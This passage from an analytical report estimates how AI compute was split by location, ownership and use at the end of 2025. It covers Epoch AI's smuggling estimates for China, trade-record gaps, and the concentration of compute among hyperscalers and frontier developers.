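Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere. The model therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers as having reached China, and for Megaspeed the range starts at zero. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 20 percent. Then it scales the result up for smuggling that nobody detected:

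smuggled compute = alleged compute × fraction that really reached China ÷ fraction detected

A simple version of the calculation assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the rest went to China. That gives about 190,000 H100e, or 150,000 after the general discount. If investigators detect 25 percent of smuggling, the model's median, the true total is about 610,000. It is 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent and 190,000 if they detect 80 percent. The full diversion model gives 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

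The width of the interval comes almost entirely from the detection rate, which is mostly an educated guess. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, 33 percent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of chip smuggling is hidden. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

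Epoch AI estimates the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Following earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For instance, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI raises the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States banned the H20, because the *Financial Times* reported that a single seller sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. It also adds some chips for buyers who bypass the market.

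The resale model gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate averages the random draws of the two models, which makes its interval narrower than either model's own. That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent, and the models share some of the same cases. The resale model's upper bound of 2.3 million is therefore safer than the blended estimate's 1.6 million for a strict test of whether the United States holds a majority.

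Two other published estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS put the total for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Both roughly agree with Epoch AI's estimate, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the three were independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from CNAS.

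### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. The exporting and importing countries should each record the same shipment, so a large difference is worth explaining. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of server trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

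Smuggling would produce this pattern. An exporter breaking American rules has good reason to hide the destination when the servers leave Malaysia, but the buyer has much less reason to hide them on arrival because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China.

The difference could also have more ordinary explanations. Two countries can file the same goods under different codes, as in the Federal Reserve's example. Countries also often record imports by where the goods were made, so China might list a server made in Malaysia as Malaysian even if it was shipped through Singapore. A difference this large and in this direction is still suggestive, but it can't prove that any particular server contained banned chips.

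In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100e, or about one per $18,000. At the same rate, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e. That is a bit more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling, so the two findings are compatible.

Investigators have found similar traces in other records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, examined six months of government records and found a consistent pattern of diverted chips. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a newsletter article that gathers recent news reports, describes Chinese financing records that list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules. Many of them are in Shanghai and connected to firms with ties to a former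 Megaspeed executive. The records don't identify the chips inside this equipment.

### Does China's 10 percent already include smuggled chips?

Epoch AI's summary of the customs estimate says that China's 10 percent includes chips made in China. The summary doesn't mention smuggled chips, but the size of the figure suggests that it includes at least some of them.

Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies China had around 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic compute, or 6 percent of the world's 20 million. Adding the central smuggling estimate brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, or about 9 percent, which is much closer to the published estimate of 10 percent for China's share.

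The comparison isn't exact because the customs figure runs into 2026. But without smuggled chips, China's share could have risen from 6 to 10 percent only if its legal and domestic supply had grown considerably faster than the world's in early 2026. That is unlikely given the limits on Huawei and on Nvidia's sales in China. The Malaysian case also shows how smuggled servers could get into the data. A researcher using Chinese import records would count the $3.8 billion regardless of what Malaysia's exporters had declared.

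If China's 10 percent share leaves out smuggled chips, adding the central estimate of them would raise it to about 13 percent. The American share would fall by three points at most, and by that much only if the customs data had placed all of those chips in the United States.

### H200s waiting in Hong Kong

A stockpile of legal chips has recently made tracing harder, because the chips have left the seller but not reached the buyer. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but runs at the same speed, so each counts as one H100e. The United States barred its export to China until 2025, when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers.

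Crawford cites House committee records showing that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the American rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in the same year. Applicants have to certify that the exports won't reduce the supply for American customers.

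Beijing has kept most of these chips out of mainland China. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had gone in by indirect routes. Chinese officials want companies to run models on domestic chips and may approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in all, for training. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

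Whether these chips count as Chinese depends on how a researcher treats Hong Kong. Customs records show that they arrived there, but they aren't in use. At 600,000 H100e, they amount to a little over 1 percent of the 50 million that the world may have by the end of 2026, so counting them as Chinese could raise China's share by about a percentage point. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

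Prices inside China suggest that hidden supplies of chips are not very large. According to a source cited by AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s was selling for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Growing demand must explain some of the increase, but buyers wouldn't pay triple for a two-year-old type of chip if smugglers or domestic factories were meeting that demand.

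Chinese companies are also buying weaker chips in bulk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Even if each card had a third of an H100's speed, the whole order would be about 1 million H100e, or 2 percent of the world total at the end of 2026. If Nvidia delivers the cards, China's share of AI chips by number will rise much more than its share of compute.

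### How much could China be making unseen?

Chips that China makes for itself are the hardest to count from abroad, because they need no customs entry. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so Huawei's share of the new supply would be under 3 percent.

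Huawei plans much faster chips by 2030, but export controls limit the inputs it needs most. Without access to foreign memory, its output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. These limits are a better argument against a large hidden stock than any count of Chinese data centers, because even if a government conceals where its chips are, its factories can't make millions of them without the necessary equipment and memory.

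The IFP comparison also gives no sign of a large hidden supply. If one million H200s have four times the computing power of a year's Chinese production, that production is equivalent to roughly 250,000 H200s, less than half of Epoch AI's figure of 530,000 H100e for Huawei in 2025.

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI examined a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that Huawei built with its own chips. He estimated its AI computing capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. We can't infer a national total from one site, and China could have spread its chips over many smaller ones. But if Huawei had millions of uncounted Ascend chips, its own data center would be a natural place to find some of them.

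### How large an error would erase the majority

All of these possible errors can be set against the amount needed to change the answer. Let *s* be the American share of the compute that a researcher has counted, and *u* the uncounted compute in other countries, as a fraction of the counted world total. Including the uncounted compute changes the American share to

true US share = s ÷ (1 + u)

If the United States holds a share s of the counted compute, its true share falls to one half when uncounted foreign compute equals 2s − 1 times the counted total. For a counted share of 72 percent, the uncounted foreign compute would have to equal 44 percent of the counted total. At the end of 2025, that was 8.8 million H100e, nearly 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output that year. China would have needed to make more than 11 million Ascend 910Cs in secret to supply it all.

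Smuggling is too small to erase the American majority. The top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips, 1.6 million H100e, is 8 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. If the customs estimate had missed all of those chips, the American share would be 67 percent instead of 72.

Most smuggled chips are probably already counted in the world total, because Nvidia sold them and they left Taiwan legally. The records are more likely to place them in the wrong country. This error affects the American share more than an omission would, because correcting it lowers the American total as well as raising the foreign one. If s is the American share according to the records, the corrected share falls to half when the misplaced chips amount to s − ½ of the world total, which is 22 percent when s is 72 percent.

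In the worst case, the count placed every smuggled chip in the United States. This is somewhat plausible because Supermicro and Aivres, one of Megaspeed's suppliers, are both American companies. If a customs analyst recorded the chips' arrival in California but missed the servers' departure for Asia, the chips would still be counted as being in the United States. The table shows the American share under these assumptions, using both the published 72 percent and the 68 percent that seems more likely for the end of 2025.

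| Assumption | Starting from 72% | Starting from 68% |
|---|---|---|
| The count is correct | 72% | 68% |
| It missed 1.6 million smuggled H100e entirely | 67% | 63% |
| It placed those 1.6 million in the United States | 64% | 60% |
| It placed 2.3 million there (the resale model's upper limit) | 61% | 57% |

The United States would still hold a majority under several extreme assumptions combined. Its share at the end of 2025 would fall from 68 percent to 54 percent if 2.3 million H100e counted as American were actually in China and Chinese factories had secretly made another million, about twice Huawei's estimated output for the year. There would have to be a further error in the estimates for the United States not to have a majority.

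Ordinary errors in tracing legal trade could be larger than smuggling, because legal trade is so much larger. But the 22 percent of world compute that would have to be assigned to the wrong country was about 7 million H100e by mid-2026. At the Supermicro rate of $18,000 per H100e, that is about $130 billion of hardware, or 28 times everything Megaspeed imported. That much hardware would be unlikely to go missing from both US export records and the import records of US trading partners.

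Converting dollars to compute could also bias the estimate toward the United States, because American companies use most of the custom chips with high compute per dollar. An error in the figures for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainiums would mainly affect the American total, so it wouldn't cancel out the way an error in an Nvidia price would. Such errors would eliminate the American majority only if actual American compute were less than 40 percent of the estimate and every other country's figure were right.

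## Who owns the chips, and how they are split among firms

Customs records show which country a chip entered, but not which company owns it. To find the owners, Epoch AI divides the chips sold since 2022 among their buyers. By this measure, five American companies (the "hyperscalers" Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about a quarter of the world total and all Chinese companies together at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

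### How Epoch AI finds the owners

Some chips are easy to assign to owners. Google kept its TPUs through 2025 and Amazon kept its Trainiums, so each company owns the chips it designed. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's Ascends to Chinese companies as a group.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners because the company has many customers and often sells to them through server makers. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's remarks to investors. Several times in 2024 and 2025, Nvidia attributed 45 to 50 percent of its data center revenue to large cloud providers, probably meaning Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI then relies on outside analysts for the split among individual firms.

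Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of that revenue. If Microsoft bought none of Nvidia's other products, such as gaming cards, its share of data center revenue was about 21 percent. Its share of the chips was slightly higher, because the largest buyers get a discount:

chips per dollar, compared with the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

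With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, hyperscalers get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar. If Nvidia sold a million of its best chips in a quarter, Microsoft would get about 220,000 of them.

The analysts' figures mostly stop in early 2025, which is a weakness because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI compared the estimates with each company's capital spending. Meta had accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Keeping that share would have implied that Meta spent a smaller fraction of its capital budget on Nvidia during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised it to 13 percent. It kept Microsoft at 21 percent and assigned about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle. A separate calculation based on capital spending gave 18 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Meta, so these shares could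 be off by a few percentage points.

The estimate for Oracle has the least evidence of the five, but it can be checked against one of the company's sites. It implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, Oracle's largest project, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed, equal to about half of those purchases, which is a plausible share for a company's main site.

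CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI (neoclouds), publishes much more. It reported adding 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI's figure for an H100 and its share of the server is 1,454 watts, so nearly all of the new chips were H100s or the similar H200s. Using CoreWeave's power disclosures for 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the company had 852,000 H100e by the end of the year, including some chips not yet installed. At ordinary rental prices, the working chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

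### Why five firms are enough for an American majority

The hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An earlier version of the data, summarized in Epoch AI's newsletter, showed a rise from about 60 percent to about two-thirds. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. This probably explains the difference, since the five companies' 14.3 million H100e make up 68 percent of 21 million but 71 percent of the corrected 20 million.

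These five companies would lose their majority only if the estimated split were far off. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums come to about 5 million H100e, and their ownership is clear. The five also own around 60 percent of Nvidia's compute, or about 8 million H100e. They would fall to half of the world total only if more than half of those Nvidia chips belonged to someone else. Their share of Nvidia's compute would then be under 30 percent, which is very hard to reconcile with what Nvidia tells investors.

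A smaller error is quite possible. In early 2026 Nvidia's finance chief said that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over half of data center revenue. Epoch AI assumes that most of the earlier statements about "large cloud providers" left out Meta. If those statements covered all five companies, the hyperscalers would own about 1 million H100e less, and their share would be about 66 percent.

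Among other American companies, CoreWeave had about 4 percent of the world's AI compute and xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, had about 3 percent. They bring the identified American share by ownership to 78 percent. The true figure is a little higher, because the data leave out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though Epoch AI notes that both companies' programs are far smaller than Google's or Amazon's.

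Smuggling matters less here than for the customs estimate. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got their chips from server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, and that none of the chips it attributes to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI went to China. Smuggled chips therefore reduce only the "Other" category and don't change the 71 percent.

The "Other" category is the least understood part of the data. It contains about 2.6 million H100e, or 13 percent of the world total, after Chinese companies and the central estimate for smuggling are subtracted. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group in it, along with businesses that buy their own chips and research bodies such as the American national laboratories.

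Nvidia's sales figures suggest how much of "Other" is foreign. The company says that 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue came from "sovereign AI", its name for projects supported by governments outside the United States. Companies own most of these projects, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main markets. Since Nvidia supplied roughly two-thirds of the 13 million H100e added worldwide that year, 15 percent of its sales would be about 1.3 million H100e, or half of "Other". The American share by ownership is then between 78 percent, if all the rest of "Other" is also foreign, and 85 percent, if all of it is American.

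That is at least ten points above the 68 percent estimated from customs records for American territory at the end of 2025. The two estimates have different errors, but a gap in this direction makes sense because American companies own many data centers abroad.

Leasing and shared ownership also make it harder to determine who owns the chips. Epoch AI assigns chips informally, by who appears to control them, and warns against using its figures as a guide to companies' financial assets. It credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Other data centers serve as collateral for loans. At Abilene, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site or a stake in it, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them but owns no part of the site. If an outside investor legally owned some of these chips, a company's share could change noticeably, but the American share would change only if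 the investor was foreign.

### How many firms it takes to reach half

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists the holdings of each hyperscaler from Epoch AI's data. (The article says that Amazon relies on AMD for about half of its compute. It should say Nvidia, since Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon.) With CoreWeave and xAI added, the largest owners at the end of 2025 were:

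| Owner | AI compute (H100e) | Share of world total | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 22–28% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | 13–22% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 9–16% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 9–14% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 4–7% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | about 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | 3% or slightly more |

Google's range is based on Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the company's TPUs, 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's compute. CoreWeave's range also comes from a published interval. For the other four hyperscalers, the range allows for an error of 25 percent in either direction, which is more than analysts disagree by. The xAI figure counts only chips in working data centers, so the company probably owned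 somewhat more.

No firm owns close to half of the world's AI compute. If the estimates for every other owner are right, Google would need 15 million H100e, three times its estimated fleet, to match the rest of the world combined. If Google's TPU compute were at the top of its estimated range and it also owned 15 percent of all Nvidia compute, a share that Epoch AI considers unlikely, it would have 31 percent of the world total.

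It takes at least three companies to pass half. Google and Microsoft together have 42 percent, and adding Amazon brings the total to 55 percent. Adding Meta instead brings it to 54 percent. Google, Amazon and Meta together have about 49 percent, which is too close to half to tell whether they pass it. The four hyperscalers other than Google have less than 47 percent combined.

The best estimate is that three firms are needed for a majority. Google and Microsoft would together hold about 50 percent if both were at the top of their ranges, and a majority would take four firms if both were at the bottom.

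Google also led in mid-2024, according to an estimate Epoch AI made that October from Nvidia's revenue and analysts' reports on TPUs. Voronoi's chart of the estimate shows 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. The TPU portion was uncertain. The chart counts 320,000 H100e of TPUs, whereas The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* cites Epoch AI for at least 600,000. Amazon has since passed Meta, partly because the 2024 estimate left out Amazon's own chips.

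The breakdown for the end of 2025 is already out of date, because the world's stock has probably more than doubled since then. Google's share may have grown a little. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. If world sales kept to the trend that Juniewicz and You found, those TPUs were about 22 percent of all the compute sold that quarter. If Google kept all of them and also bought 9 percent of Nvidia's output, it would have received about 28 percent of the new compute, slightly more than its share of the stock at the end of 2025.

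Purchase commitments point the same way. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) attributes $811 billion of the commitments, or about 40 percent, to Google. If the hyperscalers still held 71 percent of the world's compute and Google held 40 percent of their share, Google would have about 28 percent of the world total. But the commitments cover memory as well as chips, so they are only a rough guide to future shares.

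Google also no longer keeps every TPU. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own, and Epoch AI expected it to receive about 600,000 of them in 2026. Those chips would equal about 1.4 million H100e, or nearly 3 percent of the world total at the end of that year, and would make Anthropic a significant owner for the first time.

### The same chips, concentrated or divided

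Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each participant's share and adding the squares (the Herfindahl-Hirschman index). With shares written as fractions, the index is 1 if one owner has everything and 1/*n* if *n* owners have equal shares, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same concentration.

For the seven firms in the table, the sum is

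0.25² + 0.17² + 0.125² + 0.115² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.03² ≈ 0.13

The remaining fifth of the world's compute adds almost nothing if it belongs to many small owners. If all the Chinese compute had one owner and everything in "Other" had another, the index would be 0.15. Grouping the same chips by country gives a very different result:

| Grouping | Index | Equivalent number of equal owners |
|---|---|---|
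| Firms | 0.13–0.15 | 7 to 8 |
| Countries, by location | about 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Countries, by ownership | 0.62–0.73 | 1.4 to 1.6 |

The index is roughly five times as high when chips are grouped by the owner's country as when they are grouped by firm, although each chip has the same owner in both calculations. The whole difference comes from treating Google, Microsoft, Amazon and their American competitors as a single owner. Anyone who claims that the United States has dangerous control over AI compute has to justify that assumption, and can't do so with ownership data.

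### What ties the owners together

Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and TSMC manufactured nearly all of it. But neither company owns the chips once it has sold them, and their power is mainly over who gets the next ones. That power is considerable when chips are scarce, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026) describes a tight supply of both GPUs and memory. Most of the installed compute is so new that a hyperscaler Nvidia stopped supplying could fall well behind its competitors within a year or two.

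Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep ownership divided. If a few hyperscalers bought most of its chips, they could demand lower prices. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, partly by investing in them, to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating the market.

The hyperscalers' own chips make them less dependent on Nvidia but often more dependent on another shared supplier. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing. Oracle has no chip of its own and buys from Nvidia and AMD, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

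The owners also rent from one another. Meta has signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Such contracts give the tenant the use of particular machines for a fixed time. Google's contract with Meta gives Google no control over the 2.3 million H100e that Meta owns.

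Investment ties companies more closely by giving one a stake in another's success. Nvidia, for example, could become a supplier, customer and shareholder of IREN, a data center company with campuses in Texas. Nvidia agreed in May 2026 to rent $3.4 billion of computing from IREN over five years, according to DVC's *State of AI · Patch notes* (2026). It also received the right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares for about $2.1 billion.

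Broadcom helps finance its customers. With the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, it plans to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. By comparison, OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the first $35 billion of financing, for Anthropic, closed in June 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic own much of this hardware, ownership will be spread over more large firms than it is now, though both will owe money to the same lenders.

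These ties can give a few companies great influence over the market without making them one actor. Analyst Carmi Levy told Network World that hyperscalers can influence prices, terms and availability because their customers have nowhere else to go. Such market power would be a reason to worry even if no company or alliance ever held half of the world's compute.

Even if the cloud companies that rent to the same AI developer were counted as one owner, no owner would hold a majority of the world's AI compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which together own about 27 percent. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, which together own about 38 percent. Counting each group as a single owner would raise the concentration index for firms from 0.13 to about 0.23, the equivalent of between four and five equal owners. This overstates how closely the companies are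 connected, because OpenAI and Anthropic each rent only part of their suppliers' capacity.

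## Who uses the chips, at home and across borders

The owner of an AI chip often has little say over what it computes. At the end of 2025, Amazon owned about 700,000 Trainium2 chips on a campus in Indiana, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. It built the campus for Anthropic, which is probably the only large user. These chips, about 2 percent of world compute, therefore count toward Amazon's share by ownership and Anthropic's share by use.

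Under a cloud contract, the cloud company buys, installs and operates the machines, and the developer pays to use an agreed amount of capacity for an agreed time. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives five years as a typical length, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. A developer with such contracts can plan years of training without appearing in the ownership data.

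Google, the largest owner of AI compute, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for the use of 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100 equivalents. It also rents its own chips to Anthropic and others.

Some arrangements are hard to classify even when the contract terms are known. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centers and sells access to them. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI neither pays for it nor can switch it to research. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models in a similar way, but Epoch AI includes that compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. It is probably about a tenth of the total. These choices affect comparisons between developers but not the American share, since all these companies are American.

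### What the leading developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 20 to 30 percent of the world's running AI compute. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how long new chips go uninstalled. Even including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half.

The AI Chip Users data, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, give a separate estimate for each of these five developers (xAI is now called SpaceXAI). The last column below assumes 16 million H100e were running worldwide, which corresponds to a one-quarter installation delay.

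| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
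| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

These intervals are too wide to rank OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with confidence, but Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic.

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it used, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, which gives roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. After small corrections, the capacity is about 1,950 megawatts, so the estimate is about 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring because spending and electricity are different kinds of evidence.

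The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 865 H100e per megawatt. The rate is lower than the one for OpenAI because roughly half of Anthropic's capacity was Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42 percent of OpenAI's. If its compute were in the same proportion, Anthropic would have only about 730,000 H100e, but the higher estimate is more plausible. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips. The Indiana campus and a second Amazon site that Anthropic probably uses already account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rents elsewhere.

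SpaceXAI was the easiest to count because it owned most of what it used. Its two Colossus sites had 554,000 H100e running, and Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity. (The method page gives 635,000 instead of 615,000, which makes no difference here.)

### Why owning a quarter of the chips didn't put DeepMind first

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly three times what OpenAI used, yet DeepMind probably had slightly less than OpenAI. Epoch AI gets from one figure to the other in three steps:

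DeepMind's compute = chips Google owned × fraction running × fraction for DeepMind

1.58 million ≈ 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46

The last fraction is the hardest to estimate. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes both chips rented to outside customers and the computing that runs DeepMind's Gemini models for paying businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, or about 46 percent of the total. The rest of the internal half supports advertising, search, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

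Meta has no comparable cloud business, but it runs recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems support more than $200 billion a year in advertising, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of compute. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Later that year it hired heavily for its new laboratory and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory got about 52 percent of Meta's running chips, with an interval from 33 to 81 percent, and calls this a rough guess.

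These guesses could be wrong by enough to make DeepMind the largest user, but not by enough to make any developer a majority user. Even at the top of its interval, DeepMind would have only 16 percent of the 16 million H100e. Ownership is considerably more concentrated than use. Three companies together owned a majority of the chips, while the five leading developers together used only 38 percent.

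The 38 percent depends on the installation delay. If the delay was two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running, including fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips. Reducing those two estimates to match brings the five developers to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 percent, compared with 51 percent using the original medians. They were probably still short of half, though not by much if the delay was that long.

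### Does an American majority hold by use?

All five developers are American, so they put the American share by use at 38 percent before counting anyone else. Epoch AI's models also allow a rough estimate of several other American uses:

| Use at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| The five frontier developers | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Meta's recommendation systems and other core business | 0.8 million | 5% |
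| Google's own products, apart from DeepMind's work | 0.7 million | 5% |
| Microsoft's running of OpenAI's models, on a high estimate | 0.4 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 7.9 million | 49% |

Identified American users therefore had close to half of the running compute, and the rest includes what every other American business, university and agency used. The United States would lack a majority by use only if practically all of the rest served foreign users, which is very unlikely because it served most of the customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. With a two-quarter delay, the first three rows would total about 58 percent.

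The remainder is the least documented part of the world's compute. Epoch AI suggests that it goes to smaller language model companies, to firms that run openly released models, and to AI for images, biology and robotics, but doesn't attempt a breakdown. Cloud companies don't publish how much of their AI capacity goes to customers of each nationality. The claim that Americans use a majority of the world's AI compute therefore relies partly on inferring who the customers are likely to be. There is more direct evidence for an American majority by location or ownership.

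### Frontier compute is growing into the total

By the same estimates, the five developers had about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later. Their compute grew about fourfold while the world's stock tripled, rising from about 21 percent to 31 percent of the total for all chips sold to date. The 2024 figures are less certain, especially for DeepMind, because Epoch AI estimates its share of Google's fleet that year at anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

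If this continues, compute will become more concentrated by use. Epoch AI offers a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent between them and grow a third faster than the world. Their joint share after *t* years is

share = 20% × 1.33^t

The two companies' combined share doubles in two and a half years, passes half in early 2029, a little after three years, and reaches about 80 percent within five. Even then, the two would be competitors, and neither would necessarily have a majority.

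AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier set of AI scenarios, similarly projected that the largest two or three AI companies would each have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute by December 2027. If OpenAI's compute grew a third faster than the world's, its share would rise from 11 percent at the end of 2025 to about 19 percent by December 2027.

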